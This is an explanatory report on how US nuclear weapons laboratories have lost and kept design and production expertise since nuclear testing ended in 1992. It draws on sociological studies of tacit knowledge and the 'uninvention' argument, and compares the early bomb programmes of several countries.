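# How nuclear weapons laboratories lose and keep expertise after the end of testing

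## What weapons laboratories do and what changed when testing stopped

Nuclear weapons laboratories design a country's nuclear warheads and are responsible for them as long as they stay in service. For almost half a century, the American laboratories relied on testing to do this. A team designed a warhead, predicted how it would behave, exploded it and compared the result with the prediction. By its own count, the United States conducted 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, 928 of them in Nevada, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). The country has kept warheads in service since testing stopped, and the laboratory directors still have to report every year on whether they will work. Fewer and fewer of the people who contribute to those reports have seen a test of their own, because the generation that did has been retiring for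 three decades.

### Who does what in the United States

The Defense Department operates the missiles, aircraft and submarines, and decides what it needs a warhead to do. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the Department of Energy, is responsible for the warheads. The government owns NNSA's eight main sites, but companies and universities operate them under contract. For example, a consortium of Battelle, Texas A&M University and the University of California runs Los Alamos. The staff numbers below are for early 2025 and come from the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025).

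| Site | Main weapons work | Permanent staff |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos National Laboratory, New Mexico | Design of the nuclear part of the warhead; manufacture of pits (plutonium cores) | 12,800 |
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, California | Design of the nuclear part of the warhead | 8,600 |
| Sandia National Laboratories, New Mexico and California | Engineering of the non-nuclear parts; fitting the whole weapon together | 14,200 |
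| Kansas City National Security Campus, Missouri | Manufacture of non-nuclear parts | 6,950 |
| Pantex Plant, Texas | High explosives; assembly and disassembly of weapons | 4,600 |
| Savannah River Site, South Carolina | Tritium, a gas that decays and needs regular replacement; a second pit factory in preparation | 6,400 |
| Y-12 National Security Complex, Tennessee | Uranium and lithium parts | 6,800 |
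| Nevada National Security Site | Former test site; experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion | 3,240 |

Los Alamos and Livermore, the two design laboratories, are between them responsible for the nuclear part of every weapon the country has built. Sandia designs the parts that arm, fuze and fire the weapons. The other sites mostly do production work, but Los Alamos also has a production role because NNSA is trying to restart pit production there.

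These counts cover everyone on a site's permanent payroll, including guards and accountants, and the laboratories also do much work unrelated to warheads. Designers are a small minority. NNSA's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, its budget request for the coming year, puts the whole contractor workforce at about 60,000. The Department of Energy (2025) had put it at about 65,500 a year earlier, so the total is best treated as approximate.

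A federal staff, which Congress limits to around 2,000, oversees them. The same budget request would pay for 1,992 federal posts, or roughly one for every thirty contractor employees. These officials set programmes and budgets, manage the contracts and check the work. Contractors employ most of the people who can design, build or judge a warhead, so when a government assesses how much weapons expertise it has left, it is mostly assessing people it does not employ.

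### One warhead from concept to refurbishment

The W80 is the warhead on the nuclear cruise missile that B-52 bombers carry. Los Alamos and Sandia designed it, and it entered service in February 1982, according to the Department of Energy's *Stockpile Stewardship Program 30-Day Review* (1999). It is still in service, and its history includes every stage a warhead can go through, each of which requires a different set of people.

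A warhead begins as a concept. Military planners specify what the weapon is for and what has to carry it, and physicists and engineers at the laboratories work out whether any design could do the job within the limits on space, weight and budget. Senior staff do this work, much of which involves ruling out options before anyone spends a year on the calculations.

The next stage is design, officially called development engineering. Physicists at one of the two design laboratories design the nuclear part. They depend on materials scientists, explosives chemists, and the programmers who write the simulation codes (large computer programs that predict how a weapon will behave). Electrical and mechanical engineers at Sandia design the rest of the weapon.

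Until 1992, the laboratories then tested the design in Nevada. A test needed drillers and construction crews to prepare a deep shaft, experimental physicists to build instruments that could transmit their readings in the instant before the explosion destroyed them, and radiochemists to analyse the debris. It also needed the designers, who had recorded their predictions beforehand and compared them with the results.

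The people who produce warheads are different from those who design them. Production engineers turn drawings into processes that a factory can repeat. Machinists, metallurgists, chemical operators and inspectors make the parts in Tennessee, Missouri and elsewhere, and technicians at Pantex assemble the weapon. These workers, like designers, are scarce. NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024) lists machinists, electricians and radiological technicians among those it wants to recruit more effectively.

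Once a warhead is in service, surveillance begins. Staff withdraw a few weapons from the stockpile, take them apart and look for signs of ageing. Technicians and materials scientists find the flaws, and someone with a designer's understanding has to decide whether each one matters. Those judgements feed into the annual assessments that go to the President and Congress. Before testing stopped, the laboratories could in principle investigate a hard case with a nuclear test in Nevada. Since then, they have had to certify weapons (formally judge that a warhead type will work as required) using simulation codes, smaller experiments and old test data.

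The last step is refurbishment, which the Americans call a life extension programme. It repeats most of the sequence, and NNSA reuses the numbering, so development engineering is Phase 3 for a new warhead and Phase 6.3 for an old one. Refurbishment therefore requires nearly every kind of worker named so far, apart from the test crews, decades after the original team has dispersed. In 1999 the Department of Energy expected to refurbish the W80 during the following decade, but the first complete warhead of the present programme, the W80-4, is due in 2027. An engineer who was thirty when the W80 entered service will be seventy-five by then. Responsibility has also moved to Livermore, which did not design the W80 but now assesses it and leads the refurbishment.

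### What ended, and when

The last American test, code-named Divider, took place on 23 September 1992, according to Army Recognition's *Trump announces first U.S. nuclear weapons testing since 1992*. The Hoover Institution puts it 1,400 feet below the Nevada desert. Nobody at the time could be sure it was the last. Congress had just passed a moratorium, which President George H. W. Bush signed into law, but it allowed some testing until September 1996, and the ban after that date would lift if another country tested. Other countries have tested since, so the statutory ban no longer applies. President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. The halt has lasted because successive presidents chose to keep it.

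Other countries stopped testing within a few years. Britain held its last test at the Nevada site in 1991 and lost access soon afterwards, when the American moratorium closed the site. France fired the last shot of its final Pacific series in January 1996. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing* dates the last Soviet test to 1990 and the last Chinese test to 1996. North Korea is the only state to have tested in this century, most recently in 2017. Britain and France kept their warheads and had to find their own ways of keeping people who understood the weapons.

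The United States stopped designing new warheads at almost the same time as it stopped testing. The newest type in the Department of Energy's 1999 list of the stockpile is the W88, a submarine missile warhead that entered service in June 1989, and the only later entries are variants of an older bomb. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress and successive administrations shifted the whole weapons complex from making new weapons towards partly refurbishing old ones. The complex had employed more than 115,000 people at 14 facilities at the end of the 1980s.

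Weapons designers lost both testing and new design work, although a country could have halted either without the other. If only testing had stopped, they would have kept a large part of their job. Instead, for most of the following three decades, a young physicist at Los Alamos or Livermore could expect to spend a career looking after other people's designs. That has begun to change with the W93, a new submarine warhead that NNSA plans to move into development engineering in the 2027 budget year.

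Stockpile stewardship, the programme that maintains and assesses warheads without nuclear explosive tests, replaced testing. Congress called for it in the defence authorisation act for 1994 and asked for the preservation of the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons, so the official purpose from the beginning included keeping the knowledge as well as the weapons. The programme's four tasks were to understand the existing warheads better, to find and predict problems of ageing, to refurbish weapons and parts when necessary, and to maintain the scientific institutions themselves.

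The halt in testing is less settled politically than it was. In October 2025 President Trump said that he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, but his energy secretary said a few days later that these tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In February 2026 a State Department official said that the United States was ready to match alleged low-yield tests by China and Russia (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). A month later another official told senators that the government had not decided what any testing programme would look like (Reuters, 2026, *State Dept*). In May the energy secretary said that there was no need for explosive testing, but that the president could order it anyway (Salem, 2026, *Wright*).

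Resuming testing would be slow. Official policy is to be able to fire a simple test, with few instruments, within 36 months of an order. NNSA has had no separate budget for this readiness since 2010 and relies on related work to keep staff in practice. This work is mainly subcritical experiments, which use plutonium and explosives but never reach a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States had done 34 of these by May 2024. They involve many of the same crews and instruments as a full test, but after more than thirty years without one, most of the people carrying it out would be doing so for the first time.

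### Knowledge that can go missing

Whether that matters depends on how much of the skill is written down. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can put into words, equations, drawings or files, and copy without personal contact. Tacit knowledge is skill or judgement that nobody has fully written down, and perhaps nobody can, so people learn it mainly by working together. A baker, for example, can write down the quantities, oven temperature and times for a loaf of bread, and a stranger can follow them. But the baker also knows by touch when the dough has had enough kneading. A recipe can describe this only roughly ("until smooth and elastic"), and most people learn it by getting a few loaves wrong, preferably while working beside an experienced baker.

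Weapons work involves both explicit and tacit knowledge. The laboratories hold a great deal of explicit knowledge in drawings, test data and simulation codes. How much tacit knowledge there is, and how much harm its loss would do, is disputed. Some sociologists have even argued that a country could lose enough tacit knowledge to "uninvent" the bomb, meaning that rebuilding it would resemble inventing it again.

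In official reports, "lost expertise" can mean several things. The simplest is that people leave. Departures show up in personnel statistics, and managers can respond by hiring, but a new employee fills the post without the experience of the person who left. In its 2024 plan, NNSA complains of long qualification periods for new hires and of needing enough experienced staff to teach them while also doing the current work. The problem extends to the federal side, where Salem (2026), in *NNSA Williams*, reports a plan to hire about 100 officials after earlier losses.

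Staff can also stop practising a skill without anyone leaving, and headcounts don't show this. The 2024 plan describes hiring as strong and the workforce as growing. Both may well be true, but recruitment cannot produce new test-experienced designers, meaning people who have taken at least one weapon design through a full nuclear explosive test. The youngest people who could qualify are now in their fifties, and their test experience is more than thirty years old.

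Tritium work at Savannah River may show the opposite effect. NNSA's administrator, Williams (2026), told Congress in *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* that the site had recently completed 13 extractions of the gas in nine months, against a previous record of eight in twelve, and he credited a workforce that had been able to continue without interruption. But he was asking for money at the time, and more raw material from the reactors must also have contributed, so the figures are only suggestive evidence of what steady practice can do.

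Finally, laboratories lose records and facilities. Somebody throws out the drawings, the last machine that could read a set of tapes breaks, a supplier closes, or a building becomes unsafe. GAO, Congress's audit office, says that stewardship without testing relies on unique facilities as well as skilled contractors, and that many of the facilities are decades old. Williams blames decades of underinvestment after the Cold War for "the degradation and loss of critical capabilities" in the factories. He says that NNSA will no longer define itself solely as a scientific steward but will concentrate on production.

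Archives, exercise programmes and rebuilt factories remedy different losses, so one cannot substitute for another. The losses tend to occur together, though. When a production line closes, its workers immediately lose their practice, most leave within a few years, and then nobody remembers which files were important. Restoring what was lost is harder because facilities and skilled staff return at different speeds. The Congressional Research Service reports that Los Alamos had made its plutonium facility available around the clock by late 2023 but still did not have enough people to make pits at the required rate.

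## How weapons designers acquire judgement

While the United States was still testing, a new warhead designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Even recruits who already knew the relevant physics needed this long, because they lacked what designers call judgement: a feel for what will work, which simulation results to trust, and how much it matters that a weapon is cold, old or slightly different from the drawing.

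These estimates come from a study by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, first published in 1995. They interviewed nearly fifty current or retired laboratory staff, almost all from Los Alamos and Livermore. Some had designed weapons, and others were computer specialists who supported the designers. The American interviews took place between April 1989 and December 1991, before the last test.

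MacKenzie and Spinardi had no security clearances and did not apply for them. They kept to unclassified matters and never asked about the design of any particular weapon, but interviewees were willing to discuss in reasonable detail how they went about designing one. The sample was not representative, because MacKenzie and Spinardi started with well-known members of the laboratories and worked outwards from them, which produced a rather senior group. They could not put the same questions to everyone, because each interview depended on what the interviewee was prepared to discuss. They let interviewees check the quotations they planned to use, and three refused permission.

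### From a calculation to a test

A newcomer began with the computer codes. By the late 1980s a typical American code had between 100,000 and a million lines, and designers had many codes to choose from. The physics in them was mostly well established, but its implications for a particular object were hard to work out because the equations were too complicated to solve exactly. One designer said that nobody could even write them all down. Programmers therefore used approximations, and they used test results to get the numbers they could not derive from theory. Nobody adopted a new code until it had reproduced the results of earlier tests. Even so, one Livermore interviewee estimated that the codes accounted for 95 percent of the physics at best, and sometimes only half.

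New designers gradually learned to judge which of a code's approximations would matter in an untried design by working on real problems beside senior designers who could remember where the codes had gone wrong before. They could not get this judgement from a manual that listed the approximations, because the people who wrote it did not know which ones would matter in a design that nobody had tried.

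The next step was to propose a design or an experiment and persuade senior colleagues that it deserved a test. A designer told Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist studying Livermore, that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached the test schedule, and that he had seen men in tears at the reaction to their proposals. MacKenzie and Spinardi, who quote this remark, describe an apprenticeship in which younger designers asked seniors with test experience to check their simulation results. Newcomers learn from a reviewer's questions what an experienced person worries about. This is hard to learn from finished designs, because they don't show the ideas that people dropped.

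If the laboratory accepted a proposal, the designer still had to wait for the test. *Representing Time*, an anthropological study of Los Alamos, reports that getting from an idea to an explosion took between six months and five years in the last years of the Cold War (McNamara 2002). Other people built the device, so designers also had to learn how manufactured parts differ from calculated ones. For example, a real part has slight wobbles on its surface, even though a code can assume a perfect sphere.

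Parts also got nicked and scratched during production. Plant staff reported the damage to the laboratory, where a designer decided whether it mattered. According to a Livermore report cited by MacKenzie and Spinardi, there were 150 to 200 such cases a month for each weapon system in the late 1980s. Nobody could write a rule for every scratch, so designers got plenty of practice at using their own judgement.

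Before each test, designers recorded a prediction of its yield, the energy the explosion would release. The prediction was almost never exactly right. Delmar Bergen of Los Alamos said that a prediction within 25 percent of the actual yield counted as "pretty good". After the test, the designers adjusted their computer code to fit the measurements and started again.

Reading the measurements was itself a skill. In a later paper, *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), McNamara describes watching a retired Los Alamos employee annotate data from a 1980s test. The employee explained that many factors could affect the quality of the data, and that someone who had never worked on a test might not know to allow for them.

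Los Alamos always had several tests at different stages of preparation, so a designer whose own test was years away could still learn from somebody else's. Designers must have done much of their learning this way. If one proposal in twenty reached the schedule, and an accepted one could take five years to prepare, even ten years of training might include only a handful of a designer's own tests.

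Art Hudgins of Livermore told MacKenzie and Spinardi that he had tried to put all this into a classified textbook but had given up because it was "too dynamic". They mention his attempt as an example of tacit knowledge, but he may have meant only that the knowledge kept changing as new results came in, so any chapter would soon have been out of date. If so, the book should have become easier to write after testing ended in 1992, at least while there were still people who could write it.

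### A very small profession

Few people completed this training. Two Los Alamos interviewees, Tom Dowler and Thurman Talley, thought the country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s and only eighty at the peak around 1976. Hudgins counted about forty at Livermore and thirty at Los Alamos, or seventy altogether. Dowler and Talley's figure of fifty may be lower only because they were stricter about who was good.

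By either count, fewer than one in 1,500 of the complex's roughly 115,000 workers was an experienced designer. Ten retirements would have removed between a seventh and a fifth of the group, and any replacements would have needed up to a decade to catch up. MacKenzie and Spinardi expected their interviewees to give much lower numbers for 1994.

### What a test could settle

Tests also kept designers from trusting their own calculations too much, because a device's failure was much harder to dispute than its cause, which people could argue about for years.

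The older interviewees had seen an earlier halt in testing, a voluntary US moratorium that began in 1958 and lasted three years. Without tests to check their computer codes against, laboratory staff relied on the codes more heavily and came to trust them more. Some senior people left towards the end of the moratorium, and one interviewee recalled that the young staff who remained were the most trusting. When testing resumed, the laboratories used an underground test to check how ageing affected their weapons. They found they had badly underestimated the effect, which immediately cast doubt on many of the weapons in the stockpile.

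This episode is the study's best evidence that tests corrected mistakes nobody would otherwise have noticed. It also suggests that experienced staff are not enough, because the laboratories got the answer wrong during the moratorium even though they still had many designers with test experience.

In 1993, with testing halted again, Los Alamos brought together 22 leading current and retired staff to discuss its future. One of them predicted that far too many people would be willing to certify new or modified weapons on little or no data. Another thought people would be especially willing if the designs were their own or they wanted to please someone in Washington. The same person suggested that, without tests, the country should consider giving up its ability to design and certify nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi found no sign of disagreement in the record of the meeting.

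Designers learned less from a successful test than one might expect. Instruments inside the device would have stopped it from working, so most of the data measured the sum of everything that happened over a period of time. Harry Hoyt of Los Alamos explained that several models could account for the same total.

Suppose a code overestimates the energy from one part of a process by ten units and underestimates the energy from another part by ten. The errors cancel and the predicted yield is correct, so the designers have good reason to trust the code. Then they use it for a new design that depends more heavily on the first part, and the yield falls short of the prediction. Hoyt worried that a model could look fine in one set of circumstances and be completely wrong in another, and that nobody knew in advance which circumstances those were. Bergen also recalled codes that had given the right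 answer without anyone knowing why.

The laboratories tried to deal with this problem by using between 10 and 30 percent of American tests to check models of the physics rather than to try out a weapon design. These experiments reduced the ambiguity but didn't remove it, because it was just as hard to get instruments into the right places.

Repeating tests would have helped, but the laboratories rarely did so. A complicated test could cost tens of millions of dollars, and the demand for new weapons kept designers moving on to the next system. McNamara points out that testing therefore never established reliability statistically, through many trials of the same design. Military planners trusted the warheads largely because they trusted the designers, who had a long record of making many kinds of device that worked.

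### Tests as a professional qualification

A nuclear test therefore also tested the designer. A senior designer at Los Alamos, whom McNamara calls Robert, told her that lawyers have a bar exam and doctors have medical boards. Weapons designers had never created an equivalent, he said, because everybody understood that the important people had proved themselves through nuclear tests. He wanted to know who would certify the experts in future.

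Gusterson's *Nuclear Rites* (1996), a study of Livermore, was the first full-length work to apply to Western weapons scientists the theories that anthropologists usually reserved for non-Western societies. McNamara draws on it to describe the test as the high point of the design cycle and as a ritual in which experts demonstrated their mastery to one another. For newcomers, testing was a slow initiation in which they took on more responsibility and more risk of public failure, and gradually came to see themselves as members of a small elite.

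A nuclear test would have meant little as a ritual if the device had been certain to work. A designer with several successful tests had risked failure in front of colleagues, which presumably gave their opinion extra weight when a newcomer brought a proposal.

Test experience was still an imperfect qualification, for much the same reason that a successful test was imperfect proof of a model. Senior reviewers had already rejected most of the bad ideas, and hundreds of people contributed to a typical test. A test's success might be due more to them, or to errors that happened to cancel out, than to the designer's understanding.

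McNamara arrived at Los Alamos in 1997, five years after the last test, and spent six years there as a researcher, studying the staff while working among them. People joked to her that they were relics and dinosaurs. Robert, a member of a design group, told her that they were no longer designers but "assessors", whose work was to judge defects in stockpiled weapons. He said that some of his colleagues disliked the idea.

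Some of the old way of learning had survived. McNamara met a young physicist who was modelling explosions alongside two of the laboratory's most respected senior designers. They told him stories about the design process, the days of testing and the role of intuition in writing codes, which he called "learning the lore". The laboratory had also started a formal course for new designers. Newcomers could still work beside people with test experience and have their calculations criticised, but they could no longer check their understanding against a nuclear test in Nevada.

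### How far to trust the designers' account

Most of this evidence comes from people who had reason to want testing to continue. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that some of the testimony was part of a long struggle to prevent a test ban, and that some might be the self-justification of an elite whose occupation was under threat. They refer particularly to a 1987 report to Congress by three members of Livermore's staff. The figure for damaged parts and several of their strongest quotations about judgement and peer review come from that report rather than from the interviews.

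The numbers also come from very few people. The ten years of training, the total of seventy designers, the estimate of how much physics the codes captured and the story of the abandoned textbook all come from one interview with Hudgins in December 1990. MacKenzie and Spinardi used notes, not transcripts, for that interview and for those that produced the other training and headcount figures and the 25 percent standard. Interviewees could correct their quotations, so they probably did say these things. But "five years" and "ten years" are the impressions of senior staff, and nobody seems to have measured how quickly new designers improved.

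Better evidence for the role of tacit knowledge comes from people who had an interest in denying it. The minority of laboratory staff who favoured a test ban had reason to argue that codes and written records were enough, but according to MacKenzie and Spinardi, they did not deny that tacit knowledge played a part. The computer specialists might have been expected to promote their codes, but none claimed that the codes were sufficient, and some gave good reasons for thinking that they were not. The study also draws on the history of countries that struggled to copy existing bombs, which does not depend on what American designers said about themselves.

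McNamara's fieldwork provides a partial check from a period when the pressures had changed. By the late 1990s, managers at Los Alamos were telling Congress and new employees that stewardship was working without tests, and the laboratory's funding depended on it. Designers who still insisted that test experience mattered were contradicting the official message. But they were not neutral, because, as McNamara observes, they were defending the skills their own standing depended on. McNamara was not a complete outsider either, since her 2006 paper is a Sandia document.

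She also disputes that the end of testing would steadily weaken the laboratories. By 2006 many of the most experienced designers and engineers had left, yet she judged the weapons programmes to be "remarkably healthy", with committed recruits and no open challenge to the credibility of the stockpile. In her view, a community that keeps its mission and sense of identity can develop new ways of judging weapons. Her evidence is a useful corrective to the designers' gloomier predictions, but it mainly shows that the laboratories had kept their confidence and that other people still believed them. Confidence had also been high during the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, until a test showed that some of it was misplaced.

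The evidence that designers relied on unwritten judgement is therefore stronger than the evidence that only nuclear tests could teach it. Laboratory staff who supported a test ban accepted that designers relied on such judgement, but evidently did not think this was enough to justify continued testing. The need for judgement may vary with the weapon. Most of the interviewees had spent their careers on highly sophisticated designs, in which small changes could spoil performance, and everyone involved agreed that these required experienced people. Carl Haussmann of Livermore said that much of the physics of nuclear weapons was "quite forgiving", and MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the role of judgement is more open to dispute for larger, more basic designs.

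## The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

If weapons designers learn their judgement mainly from other designers, a country that stops making nuclear weapons for long enough may run out of people who can teach it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if every country stopped, the bomb could be "uninvented". They drew on interviews with designers and on a history of how countries first learned to build the bomb, which makes up a large part of the article. MacKenzie (1996) reprinted the article almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines*.

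MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, because libraries do not hold everything a builder needs. Most people who write about nuclear weapons assume the opposite. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote a group of prominent American defence scholars who compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to the discovery of fire, which nobody can undo. On this view, governments can dismantle their warheads, but the knowledge will still be in the libraries. MacKenzie and Spinardi agree that half a century of official releases, leaks and ordinary physics publishing had put much of the explicit knowledge beyond recall.

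### Four premises and a conclusion

MacKenzie and Spinardi do not number their steps, but the argument has four premises:

1. People need tacit knowledge as well as explicit knowledge to design and produce nuclear weapons.
2. Tacit knowledge passes from person to person through shared work, and people who stop practising a skill gradually lose it.
3. If design and production stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, everyone with the tacit knowledge would have died or lost the skill, and nobody would have learned it from them.
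4. Nobody could recover the skill simply by studying the documents and weapons left behind, because these never contained it.

A country that wanted nuclear weapons again would therefore have to develop much of the skill itself, which would be closer to reinventing the bomb than to copying it.

MacKenzie and Spinardi claim only that nuclear weapons would be uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense", not that they would vanish and nobody could ever make one again. They compare the situation to that of archaeologists who believe they have recovered the Stone Age skill of shaping flint. With no instructions to follow, the archaeologists had to learn by trial and error, and they still cannot be sure that they work the stone as their ancestors did. Similarly, a laboratory that relearned how to make an old warhead might produce one that looked like the original and met every written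 specification, and still not know whether the two were equivalent.

Uninvention could be deliberate or accidental. In the deliberate kind, governments disarm and let the skill die. MacKenzie and Spinardi don't think this would be enough to keep the world disarmed. Governments would also have to control fissile materials (the plutonium and enriched uranium that bombs require) and become convinced that they were safer without the weapons. But the loss of skill would slow rearmament. If rebuilding took years and a large staff, inspectors and intelligence agencies would have a better chance of noticing before it succeeded.

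In accidental uninvention, governments keep their weapons but lose the knowledge behind them. Designers retire, parts age, technicians replace them with nearly identical ones, and fewer people can judge whether the differences matter. A senior figure at Los Alamos asked what would happen if, twenty years later, a team noticed that a stored weapon had changed in appearance and called the laboratory for advice. MacKenzie and Spinardi said they did not know whether the team could rely on the answer. The laboratories still receive such calls now that the twenty years have passed.

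### What newcomers had to learn for themselves

No country has let a weapons programme lapse for two generations and then restarted it, so nobody can test the argument directly. MacKenzie and Spinardi looked instead at countries that tried to build a bomb after others had succeeded. If explicit knowledge were enough, a team with a detailed description of a working bomb should have been able to build one much faster than its inventors did.

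The argument begins with the bomb's inventors. They had the main idea by April 1943, when the physicist Robert Serber explained it to the first recruits at Los Alamos in five lectures. Some eminent physicists thought the rest would be simple. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to bother joining, saying that once there was enough plutonium it would be easy to put a bomb together. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, had thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the whole laboratory was for 43 people, including five secretaries, and Oppenheimer enlarged it only slightly. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

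The physicists had clearly underestimated the practical work, but only some of what they lacked was tacit knowledge. The laboratory took on extra staff partly because it decided to purify plutonium on site. In 1944 it discovered that plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples it had studied earlier, and it had to abandon one of its two main designs. Anyone could write down this difference once somebody had measured it, so it was not tacit knowledge.

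Other episodes fit the argument better. When the work moved into a branch of physics that few of the staff knew well, their first attempts were too formal and mathematical. They made progress after talking to Geoffrey Taylor, an experienced British specialist, who gave them a simple physical feel for the problem. The laboratory also hired an entomologist and other biologists to help study its first specks of plutonium, because they were good at handling very small samples.

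The Soviet team seemed to have a much easier start. In the second half of 1945 its leader, Yuli Khariton, received a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and spied for the Soviet Union. Khariton's group had ideas of its own but decided that copying the American design would be safer. He asked for 70 people to staff the first design facility and was asked why he needed so many. He ended up needing many times that number, and an experienced mechanical engineer had to take charge of the engineering work. The first test came four years later, in 1949. Khariton later said that Fuchs's papers had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because his staff had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

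Khariton had some reason to stress his own scientists' work and how little they owed to a spy. A team working for Stalin also had good reason to check stolen documents before relying on them, so it may have repeated some experiments out of caution rather than because the documents were inadequate. But caution is less likely to explain why the team had trouble making parts it already had drawings of.

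More than twenty members of a British mission had worked at Los Alamos, some of them in central roles. They had to leave their written records behind, but after the war they compiled a manual from memory, hoping to reproduce the American bomb without repeating "all the laborious Los Alamos work". They could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but nobody in the mission had worked on every part of the project, and knowing what a finished component should be like was not enough to make one.

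In 1944, planners expected the whole British atomic research establishment, including reactors, to need fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952, the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial employees, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. The British also changed the design twice, so their bomb was not a copy of the American one. They made the first change because they thought the American way of assembling the bomb would be unsafe in their aircraft.

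The dates below are MacKenzie and Spinardi's, and they treat them as approximate.

| Country | Weapons programme began | First test | Years taken | Contact with an earlier design team | Tried to copy an earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No evidence of it |
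| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | No | No evidence of it |

Having a design to copy does not seem to have saved much time. But the development times include the years needed to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, which usually cost far more and took far more people than designing the bomb. Countries also differed in wealth and urgency. Britain had less to spend than the United States, and other parts of its government were reluctant to release skilled staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the record does not support any statement of the form "it takes so many years to design a nuclear weapon".

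Livermore's case avoids some of these complications, because its staff could use American stocks of fissile material and see Los Alamos's data and drawings. Even so, its first two tests, in 1953, failed, and one device left the tower that held it standing. Livermore did not have a successful test until 1955. However, it had deliberately tried something different from Los Alamos, so its failures may show only that new ideas are risky.

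The foreign programmes are evidence against this argument. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every programme's first test worked. If newcomers lacked something important that only experienced people could teach, one might expect at least one of those tests to have failed. The newcomers had presumably acquired the skill they needed before their first tests, through years of smaller experiments and at great expense. So a determined state could recover that skill without a teacher in a few years if it spent enough.

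Iraq spent heavily on trying to build a nuclear weapon but did not succeed. Its programme seems to have begun in the mid-1970s, and international inspectors examined it in unusual detail after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had access to much more public explicit knowledge than earlier programmes, and could buy equipment that they had to invent. The Iraqis had searched the literature thoroughly, obtained relevant computer programs and bought specialised machinery from companies in several Western countries and Japan. They had produced at least five designs, none of them final. An American designer called them all primitive, though each was better than the one before. One inspector suggested that the bomb could go off if it fell off a desk.

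MacKenzie and Spinardi's best answer to the suggestion that modern equipment has made tacit knowledge unnecessary is Iraq, whose great weakness, according to an assessment they quote, was its "lack of skilled personnel". But in 1981 Israel had bombed the reactor that may have been Iraq's intended source of plutonium, which left the Iraqis with the harder task of enriching uranium, and experts disagreed about how close they were by 1991. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, adds that Western intelligence agencies misjudged the programme because they expected Iraq to start where other countries had left off. Iraq was instead enriching uranium with a method the Americans had used during the Second World War.

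These histories show that having a design is far from enough to build a bomb. They are weaker evidence about what else was needed. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that it could have been explicit knowledge from metallurgy or engineering that the physicists had not read. They think the history suggests otherwise, but the historians they relied on were not trying to answer this question.

A country that has forgotten how to build nuclear weapons also differs from a newcomer, because it would have its own drawings, test data and perhaps some of its old buildings. After two generations its staff might, like Khariton's, have excellent documents and no experience, but they would have far more of those documents. The histories do not show how much difference this would make.

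### Why rebuilding could be easier than inventing

MacKenzie and Spinardi made three concessions about how much work a rebuilding country could avoid. One is that it would know a bomb could be built. Until 1945 the German and Soviet governments doubted that a bomb was feasible enough to justify spending as much as the Americans did, and the bombing of Hiroshima removed that doubt. The British test of 1952 then helped persuade the French that a country didn't have to be a superpower to build one. Later builders also knew which approaches had worked. The Soviet team could start by concentrating on plutonium, whereas the Americans had pursued both plutonium and enriched uranium in case one failed. This kind of knowledge would be hard to lose because it can be stated in a sentence and appears in histories of the Second World War.

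Another concession is that builders can bring skills from elsewhere. Nuclear power stations employ people who know how to handle radioactive metals and calculate how they will behave, and various industries and armed forces use precision explosives. Dennis makes a similar point about the original American team at Los Alamos. Nobody on it had built a bomb before, but many of the physicists had learned to solder, read circuit diagrams and find faults by building radios as boys.

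Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that countries that later made progress towards a bomb almost never recruited foreign weapons scientists. They educated their own, and sent some abroad to train in civil nuclear laboratories. South Africa, for example, sent five future laboratory heads to Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. One of them later led South Africa's Atomic Energy Board.

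Carrigan also describes how Iran worked out for itself why many of its centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, were breaking apart. Technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, and the traces of sweat they left were enough to unbalance the machines. She estimates that Iran lost a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks of work to the mistake. The missing knowledge was tacit only in the sense that nobody had told the engineers, and once they had found it out, they could pass it on in three words, "wear fabric gloves". Some of the skill that a closed weapons programme would lose must be of this kind, and a new team could recover it piece by piece without meeting an expert.

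People can also build a skill into a machine. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA, which at first worked only for the one technician in each laboratory who had "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine and train people to use it. If civil industry keeps doing this with skills that weapons builders need, rebuilding the weapons will become easier, even if nobody does any weapons work.

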